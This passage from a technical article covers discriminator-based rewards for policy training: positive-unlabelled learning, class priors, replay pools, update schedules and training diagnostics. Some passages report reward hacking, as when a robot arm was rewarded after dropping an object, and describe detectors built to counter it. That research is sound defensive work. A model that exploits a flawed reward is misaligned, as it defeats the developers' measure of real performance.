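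With this *non-negative correction*, the error on new digits stayed low. When the estimate for a batch falls below a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, raising the scores of the unlabelled examples and lowering those of the good ones. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the correction to data in which one class is much rarer than the other, just as good outputs are rare when a policy is still weak.

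The correction limits how much the discriminator can reject overall, but it doesn't determine which outputs to accept. In the numerical example, if the human texts keep their score of 0.99, the estimate returns to zero once the average loss on policy outputs reaches 1.38. This happens if 30% of the outputs score 0.99 and the rest score 0, but also if every output scores 0.75, which would be another flat reward. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which of these solutions the network learns depends on the kinds of pattern it learns most easily.

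### The ideal PU score

Each possible output y contributes −ηρ log D − (π − ηρ) log(1 − D) to the uncorrected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D = ηρ/π

wherever that is at most 1. The score is the density ratio times the class prior. If ηρ is larger than π, the loss keeps falling as D approaches 1. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, derive an equivalent formula for image generators. They also show that D equals η everywhere once the generator matches the real images, whereas an ordinary discriminator would settle at 0.5.

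Suppose 30% of a policy's outputs are distributed like human text and the rest never occur in human text. For the good outputs, π is 0.3ρ, so an ordinary ideal discriminator scores them 1/1.3, or 0.77, and scores the bad ones 0. PU learning with η = 0.3 scores the good outputs 1 and the bad ones 0. The table shows how the good outputs' scores change as the policy improves, while the bad ones always score 0.

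| Share of good outputs | Ordinary training | PU, η stays at 0.3 | PU, η updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

With η fixed, good outputs score lower as the policy produces more of them, because the ideal PU score, averaged over all the policy's outputs, always equals η. Once more than about 43% of the outputs are good, the good ones score lower than they would with ordinary training.

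The ordinary discriminator in this example already separates good outputs from bad ones. In standard GRPO, scores of 0.77 and 0 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. PU learning is therefore mainly useful when a real discriminator would otherwise use an irrelevant cue to push the 0.77 towards 0.

When all the drafts for a prompt are bad, positive-unlabelled (PU) learning gives the policy no new information about which is best. For four drafts with ideal logits from −9 to −6, the PU scores with η = 0.3 run from 0.00004 to 0.0007, even closer together than the ordinary probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the PU score restores the gaps, but the result is the ordinary ideal logit plus a constant.

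The PU loss also assumes that the policy writes every possible text at least η times as often as humans do, which is a strict requirement for long texts. In the earlier example of 1,000-token stories with an average log ratio of −0.01 per token, a typical policy story has a density ratio of about e^−10. With η = 0.3, its ideal PU score is about 0.00001, even if a reader would like it very much. The assumption is more plausible for a discriminator that reads only a short description or a few features, because many policy outputs may then look the same as human ones.

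### Tests on simulated robots

Xu and Denil tested PU learning on a two-legged walking figure and on a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The discriminators received camera images, and the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward. To reduce overfitting, both methods in the table used dropout and heavy random changes to the images, such as cropping them or changing their brightness. The methods differed in the discriminator's loss.

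| Task | Demonstrations | η | Ordinary discriminator | Non-negative PU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 0.25 | Near expert level | Near expert level |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | Slower, ends lower | Near expert level |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | Overfits from about 10 million steps | Much better, but below the best possible |

These results are averages over five runs. On the lifting task, an ordinary discriminator without the random changes to its images overfitted from the start, and the policy learned nothing.

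Xu and Denil tested the lifting discriminators on recordings held out of training. Both discriminators recognized failed attempts, but the ordinary one increasingly rejected held-out expert recordings while still accepting those it had trained on. The PU discriminator accepted all the expert recordings, including the held-out ones. It also accepted more of the policy's behaviour as the policy improved, until the accepted share roughly matched η. That match is weak evidence that η was right, because the PU loss itself pushes the average score towards η, so the results on held-out recordings are better evidence.

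In another test, some irrelevant objects on the table had a different shape in the policy's images, so a discriminator could identify those images from the objects alone. A formatting habit can identify a model's text in a similar way. PU learning again did better than ordinary training.

They also used PU learning against reward hacking. They trained a reward model on states with known rewards, then trained a PU detector with those states as the good examples and the policy's states as the unlabelled set. The policy received the predicted reward only when the detector's score was above 0.5. Without a detector, the reward model gave the robot arm high rewards even after it had dropped the object, because the camera couldn't see its gripper. Replacing the PU detector with an ordinary discriminator made the rewards too low. On the lifting task, the policy with the PU detector performed about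 as well as one trained on the true reward.

The PU loss had more mixed results in the much larger comparison by Orsini and colleagues. It led on the two tasks with human demonstrations, but over all ten tasks combined it trailed spectral normalization and the other leading methods, partly because, like the entropy bonus, it needed a very low discriminator learning rate. The non-negative correction improved its results on the walking and running tasks but made them much worse on the robot-hand tasks, which include the two with human demonstrations.

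Guo and colleagues compared ordinary and PU training of image generators on five datasets with four losses. PU training brought the generated images closer to the real ones in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by a standard measure of image similarity. But these generators learned from the discriminator's gradient, so the benefit may not carry over to a policy that receives only scores.

### When the demonstrations are mixed

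Collected human writing usually includes some bad writing, but the PU loss treats all of it as good. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) introduces UID, a method that treats the demonstrations, rather than the model's outputs, as the unlabelled set. UID assumes that a share α of the demonstrations resembles the policy's current behaviour, and it rewards the policy for resembling the rest. Early in training the policy is poor, so the rest are mostly the better demonstrations.

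UID did significantly better than an ordinary discriminator in four of six comparisons, which covered three simulated walking and running tasks with two kinds of flawed demonstrations each. PU-GAIL, like Xu and Denil's method, treats the policy's behaviour as unlabelled. It did about as well as its ordinary counterpart or worse, because it still imitates good and bad demonstrations equally.

UID does not solve the flat-reward problem. Its training objective implies an ideal score of 1 − απ/ρ, with a minimum of 0, so every output with a density ratio ρ/π below α gets 0. With α = 0.7, the value that worked best in most tests, all firmly rejected outputs get the same score.

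### Evidence from language models

The evidence for using detectors trained with positive-unlabelled (PU) learning as rewards comes from simulated control tasks. Two papers from 2026 apply PU learning to language models, but neither uses a PU-trained detector as the reward.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, trained models that write reports on chest X-rays. Doctors' reports often leave out minor findings. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of images, and at least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32 cases. The original reports had omitted it in 14 of those. A model trained as if every unmentioned finding were absent learns to omit such findings too. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore added the PU correction to DPO, using pairs of reports that differed in whether they mentioned a particular finding.

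In a controlled test, up to 30% of the true findings were deleted from the training data. With the positive-unlabelled (PU) correction and the correct class prior, the model still reported about 76–77% of the findings that were present. With ordinary DPO, that share fell steadily as more findings were deleted.

On real reports, the correction didn't help with enlarged hearts. PU learning assumes that the known good examples are a random sample of all good examples, but statistical tests showed that the omitted cases of enlarged heart differed from the reported ones. The tests showed no such difference for the other two conditions. The correction may also fail for story writing, because a policy's good stories probably differ from good human stories in vocabulary, structure and subject.

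*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a stronger model's answer as the good example and a small model's own answers as unlabelled. The small model scores its answers by comparing them with the stronger model's, then learns to favour the high-scoring ones. On one creative-writing task, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o from 53.8% to 58.8%, while GRPO with the same kind of self-evaluation scores lowered it to 50.8%. The method uses neither the PU loss nor a class prior, so the result is only weak evidence about PU-trained detectors.

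The bug-fixing system of Damani and colleagues would be a reasonable place to test positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. Its discriminator learns to treat all of the policy's fixes as bad, even those that pass the unit tests, many of which are probably correct. PU learning could treat these passing fixes as unlabelled. Xu and Denil also derive, but don't test, a loss that adds known bad examples to the positive and unlabelled sets. Programs that fail their tests would provide such examples, though the discriminator might then use some of its capacity on errors that the tests already catch.

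### Choosing the class prior

Xu and Denil chose η by training policies with several values and keeping the one that worked best. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified nearly everything as failure when η was low and as success when η was high, so the reward barely varied at either extreme. The best value depended on the task and the number of demonstrations, although Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. This search requires an independent measure of success, which a simulator provides automatically. For stories, that measure would have to come from human raters or a separate judge model.

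Developers can also estimate η from the data. Kobayashi and colleagues used *Best-Bin Estimation*, which trains a classifier to separate the good examples from the unlabelled ones and then compares the share of each that scores above a cut-off. If 50% of human texts and 15% of policy outputs score above it, then at most 15/50, or 30%, of the outputs can be distributed like human text. The method looks for the cut-off that gives the lowest ratio, allowing for sampling error.

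This estimate can fail when the developer most needs it, which is when the classifier has found a cue that gives away the source. Almost no policy output will then score above a cut-off that most human texts pass, so the estimated η will be close to zero, and so will the PU score of every output. Having people judge a sample of outputs avoids this, and Kobayashi and colleagues made a second estimate from radiologists' labels. They consider it safer to set η too low than too high, though this may give up some of the benefit. The same probably applies to a reward. An ideal detector ranks outputs the same way when η is too low, but setting η too high can make a real detector accept bad outputs.

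The exact value of η seems to matter little in TAILO, a method that trains policies entirely from recorded behaviour. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples with Possibly Incomplete Trajectories* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) sets η to 0.2 in all its experiments and reports that the results are not sensitive to it. TAILO first uses a PU-trained discriminator to find the 80% of recordings that look least like the expert's. It then trains a second discriminator, usually with the ordinary loss, using those recordings as the bad examples.

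The first discriminator only has to rank the recordings, and an ideal PU discriminator ranks them the same way for any η low enough to keep its scores below 1. The η of 0.2 was also close to the true share of expert data in at least one set of experiments, where about a sixth of the recorded steps came from an expert. That share didn't change during training because the recordings were fixed.

The share of good outputs should rise as a policy learns, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and suggested a schedule or a running estimate as future work. Their unlabelled set contained attempts from earlier in training as well as recent ones, so its share of successes probably changed more slowly than the policy's success rate. A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs would need more frequent updates to η. A developer could have raters judge a small sample of outputs at regular intervals,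 then set η slightly below the share that the raters judge to be as good as the human texts.

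## Keeping the detector and the model in balance

Setting the class prior requires estimating how good the policy's current outputs are. Many developers instead keep the discriminator's loss unchanged and control when the discriminator trains and on which outputs.

### The controls in VARL

Damani and colleagues combine four such controls in VARL, which rewards outputs that pass a verifier and resemble human ones.

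1. Warm-up: only the discriminator trains for the first 20 steps. The policy therefore doesn't start by learning from the arbitrary scores of a new classification layer.
2. Accuracy threshold: after the warm-up, the discriminator trains only if its accuracy on the latest batch of outputs is below 80%.
3. Verifier filtering: the discriminator trains only on policy outputs that pass the verifier.
4. Replay: half of the policy outputs in each discriminator batch are recent. The other half come from a roughly uniform random sample of all the passing outputs so far, which should stop the discriminator from forgetting old mistakes.

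Filtering and replay depend on each other when few outputs pass the filter. At a pass rate of 2%, a step with 1,024 stories yields about 20 usable ones, while a balanced discriminator batch of 1,024 texts needs 512. Even if only half of those 512 had to be recent, the 256 recent stories would have to come from the last dozen or so steps or include repeats.

Damani and colleagues didn't test any of the four controls separately. Their comparisons changed the discriminator's input, the way the two rewards combine and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. One run removed both the verifier reward and the filtering from VARL, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect. They say engineering reduced the instability of training but didn't eliminate it. The results support using the four controls together, but any one of them might be unnecessary.

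### When to update the detector

The 80% rule is at least ten years old. In *Learning a Probabilistic Latent Space of Object Shapes via 3D Generative-Adversarial Modeling*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a generator of three-dimensional shapes and found that the discriminator usually learned much faster than the generator. They skipped the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the previous batch was above 80%, and observed steadier training and better shapes. *Inferring 3D Shapes from Image Collections using Adversarial Networks* (2019) used 75% instead, and neither threshold comes from a theory of how accurate a discriminator should be.

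For an ideal discriminator with equal numbers of texts from each source, accuracy is

½ (1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |ρ(y) − π(y)|

TV is the *total variation distance* between the wanted source ρ and the policy π. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never overlap. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a distance of 0.6. If the sources are further apart, the rule stops the discriminator before it reaches the ideal score, so its logit may be a poor estimate of the density ratio. The rule also doesn't limit the logits directly, so a discriminator with 79% accuracy can still give most drafts a logit near −9.

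A developer can base the rule on the reward instead. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Part of its reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the chords came from real music. The discriminator trained after every fifth update to the model for the first 200 updates. After that, it trained only when the model's chords were passing as real, meaning that this part of the reward had averaged more than 1.0 (a D of about 0.63) over the last three updates.

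The discriminator trained only 67 times in 1,000 policy updates, including 27 times in the last 800, but this was enough to prevent the policy from repeating a few safe chords. A measure of variety was 20.8 without the discriminator, 26.6 with it and 27.9 for real music. With the discriminator, the chords also fitted the melody slightly better. But Wu, Brade and colleagues did not test the effect of the update rule separately from that of the discriminator, so a fixed schedule might have worked as well.

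Other researchers worry that the detector will fall behind the model. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. Its method uses several updates, replay and clipped rewards. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of random physical processes, trains its discriminator five times per generator update to keep it ahead of the generator. This schedule may not suit a policy that receives only scores, because the StocBench generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, and a penalty keeps that gradient from becoming too steep.

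### Adding outputs from earlier policies

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested replay on its own. They started from generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye, Dong and colleagues used to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. In GAD, the discriminator learns to score the policy's responses, called *negatives*, below GPT-5-Chat's, and all the negatives come from the current version of the policy.

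Ma and colleagues take half of each discriminator batch from a pool that covers roughly the last 16 steps. Each entry contains a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's response and an earlier response by the policy. These entries replace new ones, so the discriminator trains on the same number of examples as in GAD. The policy's updates still use only new responses.

To see what this does to the reward, let ρ(y) be the probability that GPT-5-Chat writes y, π(y) the current policy's probability and h(y) the probability in the pool. With current negatives only, the ideal score is log(ρ/π) plus a constant that depends on the prompt. If a share λ of the negatives comes from the pool, their distribution is (1 − λ)π + λh, and the ideal score becomes

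log(ρ / ((1 − λ)π + λh)) = log(ρ/π) − log(1 − λ + λh/π)

again plus a constant. The last term is zero for an output that is as common in the pool as in the current policy. If the policy has only just begun to write an output, h is near zero and the score rises by at most −log(1 − λ), or 0.69 when λ is one half. If the policy has almost stopped writing an output, h/π is large and the score can fall by any amount.

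Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of response, A and B. GPT-5-Chat writes A 80% of the time, the current policy writes it 20% of the time, and it makes up 50% of the pool. With current negatives only, A's score exceeds B's by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

With half of the negatives from the pool, A makes up 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 35% of the negatives and B makes up 65%. The gap shrinks to

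log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

This smaller gap wouldn't change the policy's update, because GAD uses standard GRPO, which cancels the size of the gap when a group contains only two different rewards. The pool matters once there are at least three kinds of response. Suppose a policy used to invent answers and has recently switched to refusing. The probabilities in the table are made up for illustration.

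| Response | GPT-5-Chat | Current policy | Pool | Score, current negatives only | Score, half from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Invented answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.69 | −0.81 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −1.18 | −0.86 |

With only current negatives, an invented answer scores nearly as well as a correct one, because the policy now writes so few invented answers. In a group with two correct answers, one invented answer and five refusals, the invented answer's reward is 1.13 above the group's mean, so the policy would start inventing answers again. With the pool, the invented answer's reward is 0.38 below the mean.

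The pool also introduces a bias. If the policy already matches GPT-5-Chat, the ideal score with current negatives is the same for every output, so it doesn't push the policy to change. With the pool, the score still penalizes whatever the policy used to write too often, which pushes the policy past its target. A pool of only 16 steps limits this bias because the old outputs soon drop out. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool gives a better estimate of the reward when the noise it removes exceeds the squared bias it adds, but they assume this condition holds and don't measure it.

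### What the pool changed in practice

The experiments used two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three pairs of runs each. Both runs in a pair started from the same checkpoint and used the same data order. Three judge models rated the responses on four sets of chat prompts, and the table shows averages over these sets. A score of 50 means the judge rated the policy's responses as highly as the reference answers.

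| Policy | Judge | Before training | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's average scores. These gains are small, but GAD itself had added only 0.6 to 4.1 points. The pool raised scores in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set, but these are not independent tests because the judges rated the same responses.

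In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy before each of its 748 updates. Accuracy was how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's response above the current policy's response to the same prompt.

| Discriminator's accuracy | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over training | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
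| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

The discriminator's accuracy was steadier and slightly higher on average with the pool, so the pool probably didn't help by weakening the discriminator. But the comparison uses only one pair of runs, and successive measurements within a run are related. Each discriminator also faced a different policy, so a steadier policy could have produced the steadier accuracy.

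Ma and colleagues had both discriminators score the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The rank correlation between their scores for each prompt averaged 0.80, so the two would have rewarded somewhat different responses. The comparison didn't include an independent ranking to show which discriminator's order was better. It also didn't include two GAD discriminators from different runs, which might disagree about as much.

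### Why GAD tolerated a more accurate detector

GAD's policy kept improving against a discriminator with a mean accuracy of 0.894, whereas VARL pauses its discriminator at 0.8. Part of this difference comes from how the two systems measure accuracy. GAD's discriminator compares two responses to the same prompt, while VARL's classifies each text separately, which is harder. If scores from both sources follow bell curves of equal width, a pairwise accuracy of 0.894 corresponds to about 0.81 on single texts. The two discriminators may therefore separate their sources about equally well.

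How the discriminator's score is converted to a reward also matters. VARL uses the probability D and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the same small spread in logits gives a reward spread about 13 times smaller when D is near 0.02 than when it is near 0.5. VARL therefore needs a discriminator that doesn't reject outputs too firmly. GAD, from Ye, Dong and colleagues, uses the raw score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so neither the average score nor the size of the spread affects the advantages. In principle, GAD should therefore tolerate a confident discriminator better, but the two methods also differ in tasks, policies and data, and nobody has run both reward rules on the same task.

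Both models in GAD also get a warm-up. The policy first trains on GPT-5-Chat's responses for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learns to tell those responses from the policy's. Without the policy's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter policy's final score on the main test set fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Ye, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to a discriminator that could easily tell the two sources apart early on. With the pairwise loss, a 3-billion-parameter policy scored 48.9, compared with 47.9 when the discriminator classified each response separately.

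GAD's discriminator can still saturate. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), GAD brought smaller gains than the other methods that train on the policy's own outputs. The paper suggests that when a policy starts far from its teacher, as in mathematics without written reasoning, the discriminator saturates quickly and barely distinguishes between responses to the same prompt.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the standard deviation of each group's rewards by that of all the rewards in the same step. Throughout a GAD run of 1,500 steps, this ratio was below 0.15 in about 8.5% of groups and below 0.25 in about 15%. GRPO magnifies noise the most in these groups because it divides by each group's standard deviation.

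They trace the problem to the discriminator's loss, which doesn't reward it for distinguishing between the policy's responses. Suppose GPT-5-Chat's response scores 0 and two responses by the policy score −2 and −4. The average loss is 0.073. If both responses scored −3, it would be 0.049. For a fixed average score, the loss is always lowest when the policy's responses all score the same. (An ideal discriminator would still give them different scores if their density ratios differ, because those differences help it separate the two sources.)

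Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the scores in each group towards eight points that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1. The share of groups with a relative spread below 0.25 fell to less than 2%, and all the groups still below that threshold consisted of eight identical responses. The penalty, combined with a step that enlarges the bigger gaps, improved on GAD across several policies, teachers and datasets. But the penalty spreads the scores even when the responses are equally good, so a larger spread is not evidence of a better ranking.

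### Adaptive control in image generation

A fixed schedule or penalty can be too strong early in training and too weak later. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in image generators trained on few images. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart. Image quality began to fall at about the point where the overlap became too small. The discriminator was also starting to score real images outside its training set like generated ones, which is a sign of overfitting.

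They responded by randomly altering every image before the discriminator received it, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. Each type of alteration had a probability p of being applied, and the training program adjusted p after every four batches. It raised p when a measure of overfitting was above its target and lowered p when the measure was below. One such measure was

r_v = (mean score of training images − mean score of held-out images) / (mean score of training images − mean score of generated images)

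This measure is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out real images like the real images it trained on, and 1 if it scores them like generated images. The measure they preferred needs no held-out images. It is the share of real training images with a positive score minus the share with a negative one, so its target of 0.6 means that 80% have a positive score and 20% have a negative one.

Karras and colleagues got good results with a few thousand images, and the adaptive version beat the best fixed p. But with 140,000 images, every type of alteration made the results worse. Strong alterations can also leak into the output. If the discriminator receives every image at a random angle, the generator can't learn which way is up. Karras and colleagues found leaks were unlikely as long as p stayed below 0.8.

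*Deceive D* (2021) uses the same kind of control but replaces a share p of the real images with generated ones. For an ideal discriminator, this changes the odds D/(1 − D) from ρ/π to (1 − p)ρ/π + p. The outputs keep the same order, but the odds can't fall below p, so firmly rejected outputs get almost equal logits. For a policy that learns from scores, this method would have the same drawback as smoothing both labels.

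The measure r_v would work for text unchanged, since it needs only human texts that the discriminator never trains on. It would have detected the overfitting in Xu and Denil's robot experiments, where the ordinary discriminator increasingly rejected held-out expert recordings. Altering text safely is harder, because removing or reordering words can change whether an answer is correct.

### What to record during training

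The most direct check for a flat reward is the spread of scores within each group, which developers should record for both the raw scores and the final rewards. They should also record the share of groups with nearly equal rewards, such as those with a relative spread below 0.15. It helps to count groups of identical outputs separately, because no detector could rank them and they show that the policy has lost its variety.

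To check whether the differences are meaningful, a developer can take pairs of outputs to the same prompt and ask people or an independent judge model which is better. The detector's *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs it ranks the same way they do. Detecting a weak signal takes many pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and distinguishing an accuracy of 54% from chance takes roughly 600.

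Developers also need a measure of quality that never serves as a reward, such as a fixed test run on regular checkpoints. Success rates from training can be misleading. In one run of *TAD*, the method for training robot policies, the reward was random noise, yet the policy's success rate during training peaked at 42%.

Together, these records can narrow down the cause of a problem.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
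|---|---|---|
| Raw scores nearly equal within groups | The outputs are too alike, or the detector's input leaves out what distinguishes them | More varied sampling, or a richer input |
| Raw scores differ but rewards don't | The conversion flattens them | Use the raw score, and check for rounding and clipping |
| Rewards differ but ranking accuracy is near 50% | Overfitting or irrelevant cues | Regularize the detector, or remove the cues from its input |
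| Ranking accuracy falls during training | The detector is out of date or has forgotten earlier mistakes | Refit it more often, with replay |
| Ranking accuracy is good but quality doesn't improve | The policy's updates are too small | Raise the policy's learning rate, or make more updates per batch |

The updates in *TAD* may have been too small, since the policy improved only after its learning rate went up. Continuing the training with four passes over each batch instead of one raised the success rate further, to 76.6%, without new data from the teacher.
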